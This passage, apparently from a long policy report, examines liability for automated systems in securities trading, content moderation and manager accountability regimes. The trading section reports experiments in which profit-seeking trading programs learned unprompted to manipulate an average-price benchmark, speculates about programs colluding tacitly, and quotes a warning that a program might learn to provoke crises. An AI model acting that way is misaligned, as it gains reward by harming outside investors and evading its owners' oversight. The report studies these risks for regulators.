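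The liable party may also be unable to pay. Yadav uses Sarao's case to argue that one small trader can now cause losses far beyond his means. Suppose a trader who owns $1 million can choose between two programs. The simple one earns $50,000 a year. The complex one earns $200,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. On average, the complex program does $1 million of harm a year, far more than the extra $150,000 it earns. But the trader can't lose more than his $1 million, so the risk costs him only $10,000 a year on average. Even if he is liable for all the harm, he is on average $140,000 a year better off with the complex program.

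This is the most convincing part of Yadav's argument, because it doesn't depend on which standard a court applies. Her claim that errors are unavoidable is less convincing for Knight, which she uses as an example, because the SEC concluded that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the episode. A court applying negligence law could easily identify what Knight did wrong, but only afterwards.

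Yadav would hold exchanges strictly liable for the shortfall when a trader can't pay, and have them contribute to a shared fund that compensates investors. Exchanges see trouble first and can halt trading, but they also earn fees from the firms they police, which gives them a reason to be lenient. She acknowledges that traders might take more risks if somebody else covered their losses.

Exchanges also can't see what happens inside a trading firm. An exchange could have noticed a flood of orders from Knight, but it couldn't have known that they came from only 212 customer orders. Only Knight could compare what went into its router with what came out.

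### Manipulation that nobody planned

Knight's program lost the firm money, so the firm had its own reason to prevent a repeat. Deterrence is harder when a program harms other people and makes a profit. US law generally treats such trading as manipulation only if the trader had scienter, which here means intent.

Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, agrees with Yadav and other critics that this law fits AI badly, and offers experimental evidence. He and his colleagues built a simulated stock market in which a program traded shares and held a contract whose value depended on the average price of all trades, weighted by their size. Its only goal was to maximise profit. They trained two versions by different methods, one choosing from a fixed list of actions and the other from a continuous range. Both learned to make losing trades that moved the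 average price and raised the contract's value.

Suppose a program has agreed to sell a million shares at the day's average price. Other people trade 100,000 shares at $50. The program then buys 50,000 shares at an average of $50.60, so the day's average becomes

(100,000 × $50 + 50,000 × $50.60) / 150,000 = $50.20

If the shares are really worth $50, the program loses $30,000 on the ones it bought. But it receives an extra 20 cents on each of the million shares it sells, or $200,000, and comes out $170,000 ahead.

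A person who did this on purpose would probably be guilty of manipulation. The program's owner may not know it is happening, and other traders have little reason to complain, since the people who sold at $50.60 did well. In the simulations too, traders in the market gained overall, while outsiders whose contracts depended on the average price lost money.

The experiments prove that a program can learn to manipulate a market without being told to. They don't show how often this happens in real markets, which have more traders, changing conditions and investigators looking for suspicious patterns. Rauterberg nevertheless considers the problem serious and imminent.

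A scienter requirement also discourages trading firms from testing their programs for manipulation, much as a rule against only intentional discrimination discourages lenders from testing for racial disparities.

In December 2023 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, that would have removed securities law's scienter requirement for people who deploy AI. They would have been liable for the AI's violations unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Rauterberg points out that this amounts to a negligence standard in which the defendant has to prove that it took reasonable care. Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended.

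For the firm in the example, reasonable steps might include checking whether the program trades heavily in shares that set the value of its contracts. The firm could also forbid the program to buy those shares while the average is being calculated, though this would block some honest trades.

Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, considers a claim already available in futures law, failure to supervise. The CFTC would need to show that the firm had poorly overseen the people who set up and monitor its trading systems, but not that anyone intended to move prices.

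A more radical reform would drop scienter and make liability depend on the harm to the market. Its supporters argue that deterrence requires reasonably certain punishment, and that having to prove intent makes punishment too unlikely. Suppose the program's owner makes $170,000 from manipulation, and the fine for intentional manipulation is $2 million. If regulators can prove intent in only 5% of cases, the expected fine is $100,000 and manipulation is still profitable. A $500,000 fine would deter the owner if regulators could impose it half the time, because the expected fine would be $250,000. Rauterberg also favours lighter penalties that regulators can apply more often.

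A rule based purely on harm would also cover honest trades, because they move prices too. It would cover the mutual fund's sale on May 6, 2010, which did far more damage than most frauds, and any sale a pension fund made in a hurry to pay its members. Such a rule might make large investors more careful, but it might also make them slow to sell when they have good reason to.

One way to narrow the rule is to ask whether the trades would have made sense without the contract. The program in the example paid $50.60 for shares worth $50, which made sense only because of the million shares it was about to sell. The mutual fund's sale would pass this test because the fund was protecting investments it owned. Regulators could apply the test without asking what anyone intended, but they would need to see all of a firm's contracts as well as its trades.

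Programs might also learn to collude. Suppose two programs make money by buying shares and selling them at a slightly higher price, and each can set a wide or narrow margin.

| | Rival charges a wide margin | Rival charges a narrow margin |
|---|---|---|
| Program charges a wide margin | $100 a minute | $20 a minute |
| Program charges a narrow margin | $150 a minute | $60 a minute |

If the two programs competed only once, each would earn more with the narrow margin whatever the other did. But they compete every minute. A program that undercuts its rival gains $50 in the first minute. If the rival then narrows its margin too, each earns $60 a minute instead of $100, so after two more minutes the first program has lost more than it gained. A program that learns this from experience will stop undercutting, and both will keep their margins wide without exchanging a message.

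If two firms' trading programs compete less aggressively with each other, investors pay more to trade. But competition law usually requires an agreement, and scienter (intent or knowledge of wrongdoing) is no easier to establish, because neither firm told its program to hold back. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that AI models could in future facilitate collusion or manipulation without their managers intending it or knowing about it.

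### Rules that apply before the harm

Rauterberg expects securities law to rely less on punishing individuals and more on rules that apply before harm occurs. He thinks this shift will be easier for trading than for online speech, because orders already pass through brokers and exchanges that can stop them. Trading already has several such rules.

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that send orders to US exchanges. Their systems must automatically block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a set credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like duplicates or have a plainly wrong price or size. Each broker must review these controls and have its chief executive certify them every year.

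Complying with the rule could have stopped Knight within seconds, and the rule had been in force for about a year. Knight's compliance staff had decided that the firm's controls satisfied it, but they had mainly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself went wrong. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and he didn't notice the mistake. An ex ante rule therefore depends on somebody outside the firm testing whether the controls work. The SEC had never brought a case under this rule before Knight failed.

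EU law also requires firms to test trading algorithms away from the live market and then introduce them gradually, with limits on things like the number of orders. Gradual release can limit the damage from an error that testing missed. But Knight also introduced its new software in stages, and the software worked properly wherever the technician had installed it, so a test of the new program alone would have found nothing wrong. Tests are also poor at predicting how other firms' programs will react, because those programs are secret.

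Circuit breakers pause trading when prices move too far. The market had none for individual shares during the flash crash, and the SEC later worked with the exchanges on adding them. A separate rule now stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, except near the end of the day. CME Group had urged regulators to use the same limits everywhere, since sellers can move to another exchange if only one pauses. It also wanted to end stub quotes, placeholder offers at prices such as a penny, which explain some of the strangest trades in the crash.

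A pause gives buyers time to return when prices have fallen for no good reason, but it can't bring them back when the bad news is real. It also doesn't catch an error that stays within the limits, such as one that costs investors half a cent on every trade, or the program that moved the average price by 20 cents, just 0.4%.

A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. EU rules require algorithmic trading firms to have one. It would have helped Knight a great deal, but it works only if a person or an automatic limit activates it, and the firm is still left with whatever it has already bought. Exchanges sometimes cancel mistaken trades, as they did after a Goldman Sachs program bought about 800,000 options contracts in 17 minutes. The traders on the other side lost profits they thought they had made. Knight, however, had to keep most of its trades and bear the loss.

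| Rule | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders before they reach the market | One firm's runaway or oversized orders | Many firms selling at once, each within its limit |
| Testing and gradual release | Faults that show up in a trial | Installation errors and other firms' reactions |
| Circuit breakers | A sudden fall or jump in prices | Slow losses and small manipulations |
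| Kill switches | Further orders from a faulty program | Trades already made |

Regulators could also give themselves a switch that stops every AI trader at once, but this would be much riskier than stopping one firm. Suppose investors want to sell 80,000 shares, and there are orders to buy 100,000 at close to the current price, 60,000 of them from AI programs. The market can absorb the sale. If a regulator turns off the AI programs, orders for only 40,000 shares remain, and the price will fall until other buyers appear. A market-wide switch therefore needs to come with a pause in trading or another source of buyers.

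### When every firm is within its limit

The flash crash and Knight's failure each began with one program. A different danger is that many programs sell at once, even though each is working as intended.

Suppose 100 firms each have a 5% chance of needing to sell $50 million of shares on a given day. Together they sell an average of $250 million a day. If their decisions are independent, more than 15 firms will sell on the same day less than once in 10,000 days. If they all use the same model, they all sell on one day in 20, and $5 billion of shares reaches the market together. Every firm stays within a $50 million limit in both cases, so its broker has no reason to block the orders. No firm has been careless either, since each is selling an amount the market could normally absorb.

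In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that if firms came to rely on a few AI models or the same data, they might take similar positions, then sell together in a crisis and make it worse. It also said a trading program might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

These were forecasts, and the bank found that trading models that act on their own did not yet appear to be widely used. High-frequency firms and hedge funds mostly built their own models and kept people involved in decisions. In a survey the bank ran with another UK regulator in 2024, respondents described only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. The bank also thought AI could make markets safer, for example by helping firms measure their risks or letting investment managers offer clients more varied strategies.

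The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) contains evidence of harm from similar trading strategies, though it doesn't attribute that harm to AI. After war broke out in the Middle East, hedge funds cut back investments they had made with borrowed money, which amplified the swings in UK government bond yields, though the markets coped on this occasion. The Bank noted that in many government bond markets a small number of heavily indebted funds pursue similar strategies.

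The same report concludes that frontier AI has already increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures, mainly because the newest models are better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Firms will also have to repair their software faster and more often, which could cause disruption. Knight's failure began with a routine software update, so more frequent updates create more chances of a similar failure.

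The evidence is therefore strongest for a firm losing control of its own software, which has already happened. It is weaker for AI traders selling together, because crowded trades have amplified market swings without AI, and whether AI makes strategies more alike is still uncertain. Controlled experiments support the concern that trading programs can learn to manipulate markets. But regulators would have no confession and few complaints to alert them to a profit-seeking program that had learned to do this, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

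### Testing the controls

Regulators could test whether existing controls would stop another failure like Knight Capital's by running unannounced drills. They would insert a fault into a copy of a firm's trading system, connect it to a simulated exchange, and measure how much it lost before an automatic control or a person stopped it. If most firms' automatic limits worked within seconds, the market access rule would need little more than regular inspection. If many firms took minutes, regulators would have good reason to set the limits themselves instead of letting firms design their own.

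Firms could also report near misses, such as a limit that blocked $100 million of mistaken orders. Outsiders mostly hear about controls that failed, so it is hard to know how often controls work. The Bank of England wants to learn about incidents and near misses involving AI, and has raised the possibility of exercises to test AI risks across the whole financial system.

A regulator could measure how alike trading programs are by giving every large firm the same imaginary crisis, having each run its own model on it, and adding up the resulting orders. Suppose the firms would together sell $5 billion of bonds and other investors would normally buy $1 billion. Limits on individual firms would not be enough, and the regulator might require some of them to borrow less. If the firms' sales and purchases largely cancelled out, the case for new limits would be much weaker. A single round would miss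 how each program reacts to the others' trades, so the regulator would need to give the firms the new prices and have them run their models again. It would also have to repeat the exercise as firms changed their models.

Investigators could look for manipulation by searching past trading records for firms that repeatedly lost money on trades that made their other contracts more valuable, then comparing firms that use learning programs with firms that don't. If the pattern were clearly more common among firms that use them, real harm would be going unpunished because of the scienter requirement. If it were rare in both groups, legislators could reasonably wait before changing the law.

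## Content moderation: whether individual appeals can correct mass errors

When moderation software fails, users bear the loss, and the platform may not notice until they complain. Platforms and lawmakers therefore rely heavily on appeals to find and correct mistakes. Knight Capital, by contrast, lost its own money when its software failed, so it had a strong reason to stop the program.

### How one mistake removes many posts

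A large platform usually combines several moderation methods. It checks each new image or video against a database of files it has already banned. To do this quickly, it reduces each file to a short code, called a hash, that barely changes if someone crops or compresses the file. It also runs classifiers, the scoring models described earlier, and removes posts that score above a cutoff. A language model may read the less clear cases along with the rules and the surrounding conversation. Human moderators review only a small share of posts, mostly ones that users have reported or appealed.

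Suppose a reviewer mistakes a news photograph of a massacre for terrorist propaganda and adds it to the database of banned images. If 40,000 people have shared the photograph, that one mistake causes the platform to remove all of their posts and then block every new copy.

Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a database it used to remove content. According to a 2022 decision by Meta's Oversight Board, 215 users appealed after Meta removed the cartoon, and 98% of them won. But these appeals didn't correct the original mistake, and Meta left the cartoon in the database until the board took up the case.

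A badly chosen cutoff can do as much damage. Suppose 100,000 of a day's posts score above 0.9 for hate speech, and 8,000 of them break no rule. Another 100,000 score between 0.8 and 0.9, and 40,000 of those break no rule. If an engineer lowers the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.8, the platform removes twice as many posts, but its wrongful removals rise sixfold, from 8,000 to 48,000.

Software faults can also cause mass errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

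Mistakes can also spread between accounts. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of his podcast and of a project that lends equipment to queer and trans artists. According to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, this happened because Meta had taken down a Facebook account linked to both.

### From reviewers to language models

On March 19, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also worked in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. That could help people like the Welsh speakers in the earlier example.

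In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised that people would still make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of requests for some types of violation by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026). Meta also laid off thousands of staff, including people who had judged accounts and appeals.

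*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a July New York Times report on people who had lost accounts by mistake. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers until Meta accused them of fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

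*Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account in September and could reach only chatbots. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites CBC reporting that Meta closed her appeal within minutes.

These accounts seem to conflict with Meta's promise, because a rejection within minutes suggests, but doesn't prove, that software made the decision. The German news site netzpolitik.org asked Meta whether a person always reviews such appeals, and how an appeal can work if the system that imposed the ban also decides the appeal. Stroebele Romero writes that Meta didn't answer either question.

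### Mistakes during election campaigns

On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and its managers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m.

After shutting down the No Kings account, Meta apologised and said that posting, sharing or commenting very often could trigger its automated systems. No Kings replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. A Meta spokesman then gave a different explanation, saying that security software had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles and posts at about four times the earlier rate (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*).

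If Meta's second explanation is right, the coalition's posts had nothing to do with the suspension. An appeal reviewer who read them all would have found no violation, but would not have learned what caused the suspension.

Ten days later, Meta took down an Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. It was a week before the election, and her campaign was posting from a rally. Instagram told her she had until April 25, 2027 to appeal, according to *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026). The page was back by the next morning, and Meta blamed an error in its systems. If Nixon had needed the full appeal period, she would have got the page back almost six months after the vote.

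In Brazil, President Lula's re-election campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts to favour his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied bias and said about 70% of the measures on Lula's accounts followed court orders, but it admitted a one-hour shutdown of his ads and a fault in counting views (Morales, 2026, *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias*). On October 15, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day.

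Meta then listed 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's ad account within two hours. Prosecutors told the court that the errors differed between the candidates, which they thought undermined Meta's technical explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment. Lula won the runoff. When Wallace wrote, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

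These cases don't establish political bias, because reporters are much more likely to hear about a president's account than a baker's. To test for bias, an investigator would have to compare similar accounts on both political sides. The cases do show that outside pressure gets mistakes corrected quickly. Meta restored the No Kings account within hours amid national attention, and it offered two-hour reviews under threat of a daily fine. Hanson and Ault had neither national attention nor the threat of a fine to help them.

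### Meta's accuracy claim

Meta's main defence is that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts gave the New York Times these figures for a July 21, 2026 article, but the Financial Times had already reported them in June. They come from tests Meta had run since March, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In November, Meta told the Guardian that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average "when enforcing against violating content" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

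Roberts also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, those bans aren't evidence against the new models, and no one could estimate an error rate from five accounts chosen by journalists. But his answer doesn't explain why a user's appeal failed.

Even if the 13% figure is right, the total number of mistakes can rise. Suppose human reviewers make a million decisions and get 10% wrong, which is 100,000 mistakes. A model that makes 13% fewer mistakes would make 87,000 on the same decisions. If the model is so cheap that the platform has it make two million decisions, it would make 174,000. Total mistakes increase whenever the number of decisions grows by more than about 15%.

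Meta has not said that its decisions have doubled, and some of the extra decisions would remove scams or threats that reviewers had missed. By the same arithmetic, a platform that removes less would make fewer mistaken removals. In early 2025, Meta began relying more on user reports for less serious violations instead of searching for them itself. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) credited the company's changes with halving mistakes.

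As with the Welsh posts, an average can hide a group that is worse off. Suppose 90% of decisions are about posts in English and the rest are about posts in other languages. If the error rate falls from 10% to 8% for English and rises from 10% to 15% for other languages, the overall rate falls from 10% to 8.7%, which is 13% fewer mistakes. Meta's employees told the Guardian that the new systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, while Meta says the systems understand slang and local culture better. Meta's 13% figure and its employees' complaint could both be accurate.

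### Why reversal rates don't measure mistakes

Meta estimates its precision, the share of removals that are correct, by having people re-review samples of the content it has acted on. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reported that precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

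About one removal in eleven or twelve is therefore wrong, many times the 0.5% limit in the earlier error-budget example. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reported that Meta counted over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. That is more than 570,000 a day. Meta prefers to point out that it wrongly removes fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts, which is also true because it leaves more than 99% of posts alone.

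Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may judge the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. But it measures decisions about content, so it doesn't give an error rate for account bans, which can erase 20 years of someone's posts at once. A ban can also be wrong when Meta was right to remove the content, as may have happened to Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York. Meta deleted her accounts for alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them, and the hackers may have posted it.

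A reversal rate, the share of appeals that users win, is easier to collect but much harder to interpret. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. The table shows what happens under three appeal systems.

| Appeal system | Appeals from wrongly removed posts | Appeals from rightly removed posts | Posts restored | Reversal rate | Wrongful removals left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
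| Independent reviewer | 10,000 | 18,000 | 7,900 | 28% | 93,000 |
| Same reviewer, but appealing is harder | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,600 | 51% | 96,500 |
| Reviewer who shares most of the software's mistakes | 10,000 | 18,000 | 2,900 | 10% | 98,000 |

The independent reviewer restores 70% of the wrongly removed posts she reviews and 5% of the correctly removed ones, while the reviewer who shares the software's mistakes restores only 20% of the wrongly removed posts. The true error rate is 10% in every scenario, but the reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, ranges from 10% to 51%. The worst appeal system makes the platform look most accurate because it reverses the smallest share of appeals. Making appeals harder raises the reversal rate, because people who know they broke the rules give up first.

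In every row, most wrongful removals stay in place because few people appeal, and a better reviewer can't correct the 90,000 or more that are never appealed.

The quality of the reviewer depends on whether she makes the same mistakes as the software. If each is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that she repeats a given mistake is

*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

When a second human moderator reviews appeals of the first one's decisions and each is wrong 10% of the time, the second repeats 10% of the first's mistakes if their errors are unrelated, and 55% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. If an AI model made the original decisions, a second run of an identical model could repeat nearly all of its mistakes.

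Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. This lets the models learn from mistakes people corrected. But if models also take over the appeals, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train them on. And if one model makes a mistake and another upholds it on appeal, the mistake could enter the training data as a correct decision.

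### The Oversight Board on account bans

The Oversight Board has mostly dealt with individual posts, but in June 2026 it issued findings on how Meta disables accounts. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Board had "due process concerns". Due process means a fair procedure, which normally includes telling people what they did wrong and letting them answer.

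The board found a lack of transparency and consistency that raised systemic human rights concerns. It also criticised Meta Verified, a paid subscription that advertises round-the-clock support but gives suspended users no useful help, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. Board member Michael McConnell wrote that people who lose their accounts often can't appeal or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable", as quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

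A user who doesn't know which post or rule led to a ban can't explain the context or point out that a hacker wrote the post. She can only say that she did nothing wrong, which a real scammer would also say. Poor explanations therefore make appeals less accurate as well as less fair.

In October, Meta's Oversight Board pointed to recurring failures behind the restrictions on Lula's ad accounts and on No Kings, according to The Rio Times' *Meta Oversight Board Flags 2 Election Errors* (2026). The board can ask about a cause that affects thousands of people, which an ordinary appeal reviewer usually can't. But it hears few cases, and Meta doesn't have to follow its recommendations.

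### What the law gives a banned user

In the United States, a wrongly banned user can do very little. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Courts have generally applied this both when platforms remove posts and accounts and when they leave them up.

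In *Sikhs for Justice v. Facebook* (2015), an activist group alleged that Facebook had discriminated against it by blocking its page in India. A federal judge dismissed the claim under Section 230 without deciding why Facebook had blocked the page. The question of whether discrimination law should require intent, which is so important in lending, may therefore never come up when a platform removes an account. Section 230 would probably also bar a negligence claim.

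Platforms also have speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to include in a feed. This makes it hard for a state to order platforms to carry posts they don't want. Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform is still expressing itself if its owners let a language model decide which posts are hateful, since perhaps no person has made an expressive choice. The argument for protection looks even weaker when the platform admits that a removal was a mistake. But even if a court agreed that such a removal isn't protected speech, Section 230 could block the user's claim.

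A user has a better chance if the platform broke a specific promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), an appeals court let a woman pursue a claim that a Yahoo employee had promised to take down fake profiles of her and failed to do it. A banned user might try to rely on Meta's statement that people make the final decision on ban appeals. But that statement is a general description of policy, much less specific than a promise to one person, and platforms' terms usually give them wide freedom to close accounts.

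As described earlier, users in the European Union have the right to receive reasons, complain for free and take a dispute to an outside body. The Digital Services Act doesn't allow platforms to leave complaints to software alone, so Meta's silence about who reviews ban appeals is a legal matter in Europe. The act also requires reasons to be clear and specific. Stroebele Romero found that Meta often tells people only that they have broken "a" guideline, though Meta says its explanations comply.

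The outside bodies charge users little or nothing, because the platform pays most of the cost. According to the European Commission, they reviewed about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in roughly half of the cases they closed. People who take a dispute this far are unusually determined and often have strong cases, so this doesn't mean that half of all removals are wrong. The small number of disputes matters more, because Meta alone wrongly removes over half a million posts a day worldwide.

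Regulators can look for patterns in complaints. Germany's Digital Services Coordinator received more than 2,000 through its portal in 2025, most often about platforms that restricted accounts or content without properly explaining why. It has opened 26 proceedings, several of them over how platforms explain their decisions and handle complaints, Notebookcheck reports. Proceedings of this kind could improve the explanations all users receive, but they would not restore the accounts of people who never complained.

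### Making appeals correct the cause

Appeals could correct many more mistakes if platforms grouped them by what caused the removal. For the Colombian cartoon, Meta would have needed to record which database entry led to each removal and check that entry once users began winning their appeals.

A platform could use a simple rule: suspend a database entry if at least five of the first 20 appeals against it succeed. Suppose reviewers wrongly restore 5% of posts that the platform was right to remove, as in the table. The rule would then suspend only about one in 400 correct entries. It would almost certainly suspend a wrong entry if reviewers restored 70% of the appealed posts. After suspending an entry, the platform could restore every post the entry had removed.

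The rule depends on reviewers who are independent of the software. If they share its mistakes and restore only 20% of wrongly removed posts, a bad entry has a 37% chance of reaching five restorations. Someone also has to act on the result. Employees told the Guardian that some moderation teams at Meta have only half their former staff, and one employee said they had tried to raise a problem with teams that no longer existed.

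Appeals are easy to sort by cause when the errors come from a database entry, but harder when they come from a language model, which may misread thousands of different jokes for related reasons. The platform would have to group successful appeals by topic, language and rule, then test the model on similar posts. It would also have to review random samples of decisions to find mistakes that nobody appeals, such as those affecting people who don't know the platform's language well enough to complain.

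### The figures platforms would have to publish

Meta publishes how much content it acts on under each type of rule, how much of that users appeal, and how much it restores. These figures aren't enough to show whether its move to AI has made users better or worse off.

The most useful figure Meta could add is an error rate for account bans. Reviewers who didn't know the original decision would examine a random sample, with separate results for decisions made by older software, language models and people, and for each major language. About 3,100 bans per group would be enough to estimate an error rate of 9% to within one percentage point. Meta would also have to publish how many decisions each system makes, because a system with a lower error rate could still make more mistakes in total.

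Meta could test its appeals process by having independent reviewers recheck a random sample of rejected appeals, and by reporting whether a person or a model had rejected each one. If people made far fewer mistakes than models on similar cases, Meta would have a strong reason to keep its promise of human review. If they made just as many, users would benefit more from better explanations and faster corrections than from a guaranteed human reviewer.

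Finally, platforms could report every faulty database entry, cutoff or update that wrongly removed more than, say, 1,000 posts. Each report could include how long the fault lasted and how many posts the platform restored without an appeal. Meta disclosed the late-2025 bug, but users would also want to know whether Meta restored the posts.

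## Whether a person must answer for what a machine decides

A careless surgeon can lose her job, her licence and, in the worst cases, her freedom. A model has none of these to lose, so the threat of punishment usually has to fall on the company that built or uses it. Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough.

### The economic argument for company liability

The standard economic argument is that holding the company liable is enough to deter harm, provided it pays the full cost of that harm. A company that must pay $3 million for harm it could have prevented for $1 million will prevent it. An employer that is liable for its clerks' mistakes must influence them through training, bonuses and dismissals, which work imperfectly, whereas one that is liable for a model can change the model itself. If so, replacing people with software could strengthen deterrence.

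The argument holds only if someone can detect the harm and trace it to the company, the company can pay, and the company controls the system well enough to reduce the harm. An employer that rents a vendor's model may not have that much control.

Even if all three hold, companies act through managers, whose interests can differ from the shareholders'. Suppose a manager skips the tests, earns a $200,000 bonus for launching the model, and moves to another firm two years before anyone sues. The company may eventually pay in full, but the manager keeps the bonus.

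### When only one case in ten comes to light

Suppose a travel company uses a program to decide refund claims. Each year the program wrongly denies 1,000 customers refunds of $3,000 each, a total of $3 million. Staff could catch these mistakes by checking the refusals, at a cost of $1 million a year. But most customers assume the program applied the small print correctly, and only one in ten finds out that it didn't.

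| | Discoveries a year | Payment per discovery | Yearly cost to the company | Are the checks worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case comes to light | 1,000 | $3,000 | $3 million | Yes |
| One in ten comes to light | 100 | $3,000 | $300,000 | No |
| One in ten, with a tenfold payment | 100 | $30,000 | $3 million | Yes |

To deter the company, the payment must equal the harm divided by the chance of discovery, which is $3,000 / 0.1, or $30,000.

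Courts can't easily multiply damages by ten. Ordinary damages only compensate for the victim's loss. American courts can add punitive damages, but usually only if the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly, so they would again have to look for a guilty mind. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Here, punitive damages would be $27,000, nine times the $3,000 in compensation, so one in ten is about the lowest rate of discovery that they could offset.

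The table also assumes that each refusal is discovered separately. If a single fault caused all 1,000 refusals, an investigator who finds the fault will find every case. Suppose the chance of that is one in ten each year. The company then usually pays nothing and occasionally pays $30 million, which still averages $3 million a year. But if the company is worth only $6 million, it can't lose more than that. The risk then costs it an average of $600,000 a year, which is less than the checks cost, so it will skip them.

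Random audits would work better. If they uncovered the fault half the time, the payment would only have to double, to $6,000 per customer. The company would face a 50% chance of paying $6 million, which it could just afford, and the average would again be $3 million. When mistakes share a cause, improving detection is therefore safer than raising the penalty, because a very large penalty may exceed what the company owns.

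### Naming a responsible manager

Britain decided after the 2008 financial crisis that company liability was not enough for banks. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", as the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) recounts. The regime that followed began in March 2016 for banks and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of her responsibilities. Regulators can fine her or ban her from the industry when her part of the firm breaks the rules, but only if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

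One case shows how a person might have to answer for a model bought from a vendor. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly supervised the system's supplier. His fine was much smaller than the bank's, but it penalized someone who had made decisions about the project.

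The best argument for the regime is that it makes the manager who gets the bonus personally liable. She can't leave shareholders to pay the penalty, so she has a reason to ask about testing before the launch.

Evidence that the regime changes behaviour is encouraging but thin. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's survey, 94% of senior managers said it had brought positive changes. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than 10% of some 1,500 financial institutions. A bigger problem is that managers were describing their own conduct to their regulator, and their answers don't show whether customers suffered less harm. The regulator also couldn't tell whether the regime had led firms to cut executives' pay more often after failures.

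Australia introduced a similar regime for bank executives. For *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) surveyed and interviewed executives and their subordinates at 15 organisations. They found that executives felt more accountable and took more care. Sheedy adds in *Before the horse has bolted* that their staff copied them. This evidence is better than executives' own word because subordinates were also asked, but it still measures how diligent people were rather than how much harm occurred.

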